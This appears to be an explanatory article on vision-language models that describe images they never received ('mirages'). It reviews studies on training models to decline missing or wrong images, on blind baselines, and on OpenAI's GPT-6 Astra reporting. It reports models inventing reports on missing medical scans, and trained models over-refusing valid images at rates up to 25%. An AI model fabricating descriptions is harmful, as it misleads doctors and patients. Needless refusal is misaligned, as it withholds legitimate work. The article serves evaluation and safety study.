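A mirage is dangerous in practice because it is hard to notice. If an image fails to upload, or a program drops it on the way to the model, and the model describes it anyway, the doctor or the next program receives a normal-looking report. Suppose a service handles 100,000 scans a month and loses one in a thousand. A model that invents descriptions for 60% of missing scans would write about 60 reports a month on scans it never received.

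Asadi and colleagues found that consumer apps noticed a missing image more often than the bare models that developers access through an API, presumably because the apps have added safeguards. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt seemed to disable those safeguards. A failed upload could leave a line like this in the prompt if the software records the attachment and then loses the file.

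Ordinary software can prevent much of this by checking that a file arrived and isn't blank before it calls the model. That doesn't help when the wrong image arrives, such as another patient's scan. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tests a training method for both cases. The model sees each question with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and is taught to decline the last three. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of mirages on such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Blank images stopped causing mirages, and most of the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right kind, where only the details reveal the mismatch.

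The trained models also declined some questions with valid images. In four runs on one model that differed only in their random seed, the refusal rate on such questions ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A clinic might accept the lower rate but not the higher one.

Asadi and colleagues suggest a different safeguard, in which a supervising program asks the model the same question with and without the image and treats matching answers as suspect. In a companion study on heart images, a system built this way produced no mirages and kept its accuracy. If used widely, however, the method would raise false alarms whenever the text and the image both support the right answer.

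### High blind scores do not show that models are blind

Some readers took the Stanford results as proof that models can't see. Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, argued that jobs that need visual understanding, such as architect and film editor, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. He also dismissed the idea of humanoid robots in the home.

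If a model can pass a test without looking at the images, its score is weak evidence that it can see, and it can't show that the model doesn't see either. Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images", and they don't claim that every high score is invalid.

Several experiments show models using what they see. *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* (Fan, Li and Zhuang, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on Video-MME questions without the video, and they scored 42% and 37%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The paper then swapped each video for a different one with the same type of question. The models changed 67% and 60% of their answers, and their written reasoning shared few words with their reasoning about the original video. Both models always took the most probable next word, so randomness can't explain the changes.

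A model could change its answer in reaction to any new video, whatever it shows, so the drop in the share of answers matching the original key is better evidence. That share fell by about 30 points with the wrong videos but only about 20 with no video, although the no-video comparison used a shorter prompt. The wrong videos therefore seem to have misled the models, which couldn't have happened if the models had ignored them.

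The same study distinguishes between whether a model uses a video and how well it uses it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning that cited particular frames didn't improve accuracy, and it lowered the smaller model's score by 7.3 points under the stricter of two ways of reading the answers.

Models can also use visual detail that words leave out. In one task in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), the answer options are visual, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.1% when GPT-5.4 turned them into captions. Text made another task in the benchmark easier, so a text version of a visual test can overstate or understate what a model sees.

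A model may still be using an image even if its answer stays the same when part of the image is covered. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covered a quarter, a half and three quarters of each image with grey squares, on twelve benchmarks. Answers that stayed the same throughout were right 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The same models got 34% to 38% of all questions right from text alone. Some stable answers probably came from the text, but others may have come from objects large enough to recognise through the gaps.

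Training a model to decline when an image is missing can reduce mirages, in which it describes pictures it was not given, with little effect on how well it sees. On MMStar, this training cut one measure of mirages from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the proper images stayed within one point. Describing missing pictures is therefore a separate fault from poor sight.

GPT-6 Astra's results on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are strong evidence that the model can see but was still far behind people on everyday scenes. Marcus has a point about this gap, but a high blind score isn't evidence of it.

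### What OpenAI publishes

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing each score both with and without the images, video or sound. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where a model has to locate items on a screenshot, 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, and 0.84 out of 1 for transcribing the sheet music of string quartets. It gives no scores without the images. Its tables also leave out MMMU-Pro and tests of video and audio understanding, where such a comparison would matter most.

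The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. A model could do well on this test with mediocre image perception.

For the tests in the announcement, the lack of baselines probably matters little. A blind model is very unlikely to point to the right spot on a screenshot it hasn't seen, or to transcribe a page of music without knowing which piece it is. A baseline would matter much more for a multiple-choice score. At present, baselines come mainly from papers that introduce or audit tests, such as *Moment-Video*.

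OpenAI does run a comparable check in cybersecurity. It says in its announcement that exposure to old software vulnerabilities may have affected its results, so it built a second version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, though the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. A no-image baseline would take less work because it needs no new questions.
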